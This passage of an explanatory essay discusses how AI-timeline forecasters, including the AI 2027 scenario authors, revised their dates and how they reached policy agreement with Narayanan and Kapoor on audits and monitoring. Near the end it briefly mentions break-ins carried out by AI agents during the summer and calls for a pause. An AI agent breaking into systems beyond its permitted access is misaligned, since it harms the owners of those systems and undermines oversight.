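The first revision brought its authors some ridicule, and reactions depended on whether the timelines got longer or shorter. Opponents treated longer timelines as an admission of defeat, while a sympathetic critic told them that their shorter ones were overdue. Kokotajlo's median had moved much further between 2018 and late 2020, from about 2070 to 2030, but he was not yet known for predicting a particular date.

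A forecaster who wants to avoid such treatment can either give no dates or never change the dates they give. Either would leave the public worse informed. Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer scenarios for 2035 because they think their view does not allow it, and they may well be right. But newspapers therefore cannot report that they have pushed back a forecast. People who publish numbers will look less reliable than people who don't, even if both are equally uncertain.

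The team behind the scenario remained candid. They corrected their website, published years of old forecasts and gave unflattering reasons for some of the changes. Lifland wrote that his median had fallen from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Few people admit to such influence. But the team has a large audience and revises its forecasts as part of its job. A doctoral student who saw the headlines might decide to keep a change of mind private, and nobody has measured how many do.

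*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that since August 2026 the forecasts have described what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The change is reasonable, because the authors want governments to slow AI down and would not want success to count as a failed forecast. However, it will make the forecasts harder to check. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people will be able to argue about whether companies had been developing AI as fast as they could.

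### Why this exchange produced something

The joint article succeeded, but its task was easier than that of the eight-week study of sceptics and worried experts, which tried to find out why people disagreed about catastrophe by 2100. Carlini's group looked for points of agreement, most of them about this decade, and did not resolve the long-run disagreement. Some features of the exchange probably also helped. The authors used their own names, so each had to be willing to defend every sentence in public. They were writing one document, so each side could edit out caricatures of its views. People can also often agree to audits without agreeing on a probability of extinction.

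The 2023 pause letter offered its critics none of these safeguards, and they could object to its use of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper only after publication. Alexander's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is a closer comparison, since it involved much the same people and ideas. They were unsure what they disagreed about when they wrote separate essays, but found eleven points of agreement through moderated talks and shared drafting. However, the participants already wanted to cooperate, and a group that tried the same method and gave up would have left no article to study.

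There is little sign that the article changed how others argue. One reader thanked its authors for making it harder to use experts' disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. Alexander keeps some probability for AGI after 2045 partly because of Narayanan and Kapoor, but he did not sign the article and does not credit it. In 2026 the rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributed the popularity of the essay it criticised mainly to people's wish that it were true. Some of the policies both groups support have advanced, including the outside auditors in September's White House accord, but the summer's break-ins by AI agents explain that better than the article does.

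The agreement on policies has lasted better than the agreement on predictions. In November 2025 everyone involved thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later at least one of the scenario's writers thought AI would probably be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. None of the shared policies depended on the earlier forecast.

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could object that these policies are too mild to matter, and that agreeing on them lets both sides avoid deciding whether to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this. They think even the "easy" measures will be very hard to achieve, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for anything more radical. A pause would need inspectors to check whether companies had stopped.

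In their joint article, the two groups say governments should watch for secret, rapid improvement in AI, but they do not say what governments should do if they find it. METR's report was not secret and did not prove that an explosion was happening, but it was the kind of warning the two groups had wanted outsiders to be able to give. Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for a pause, which is not among the article's eleven points.
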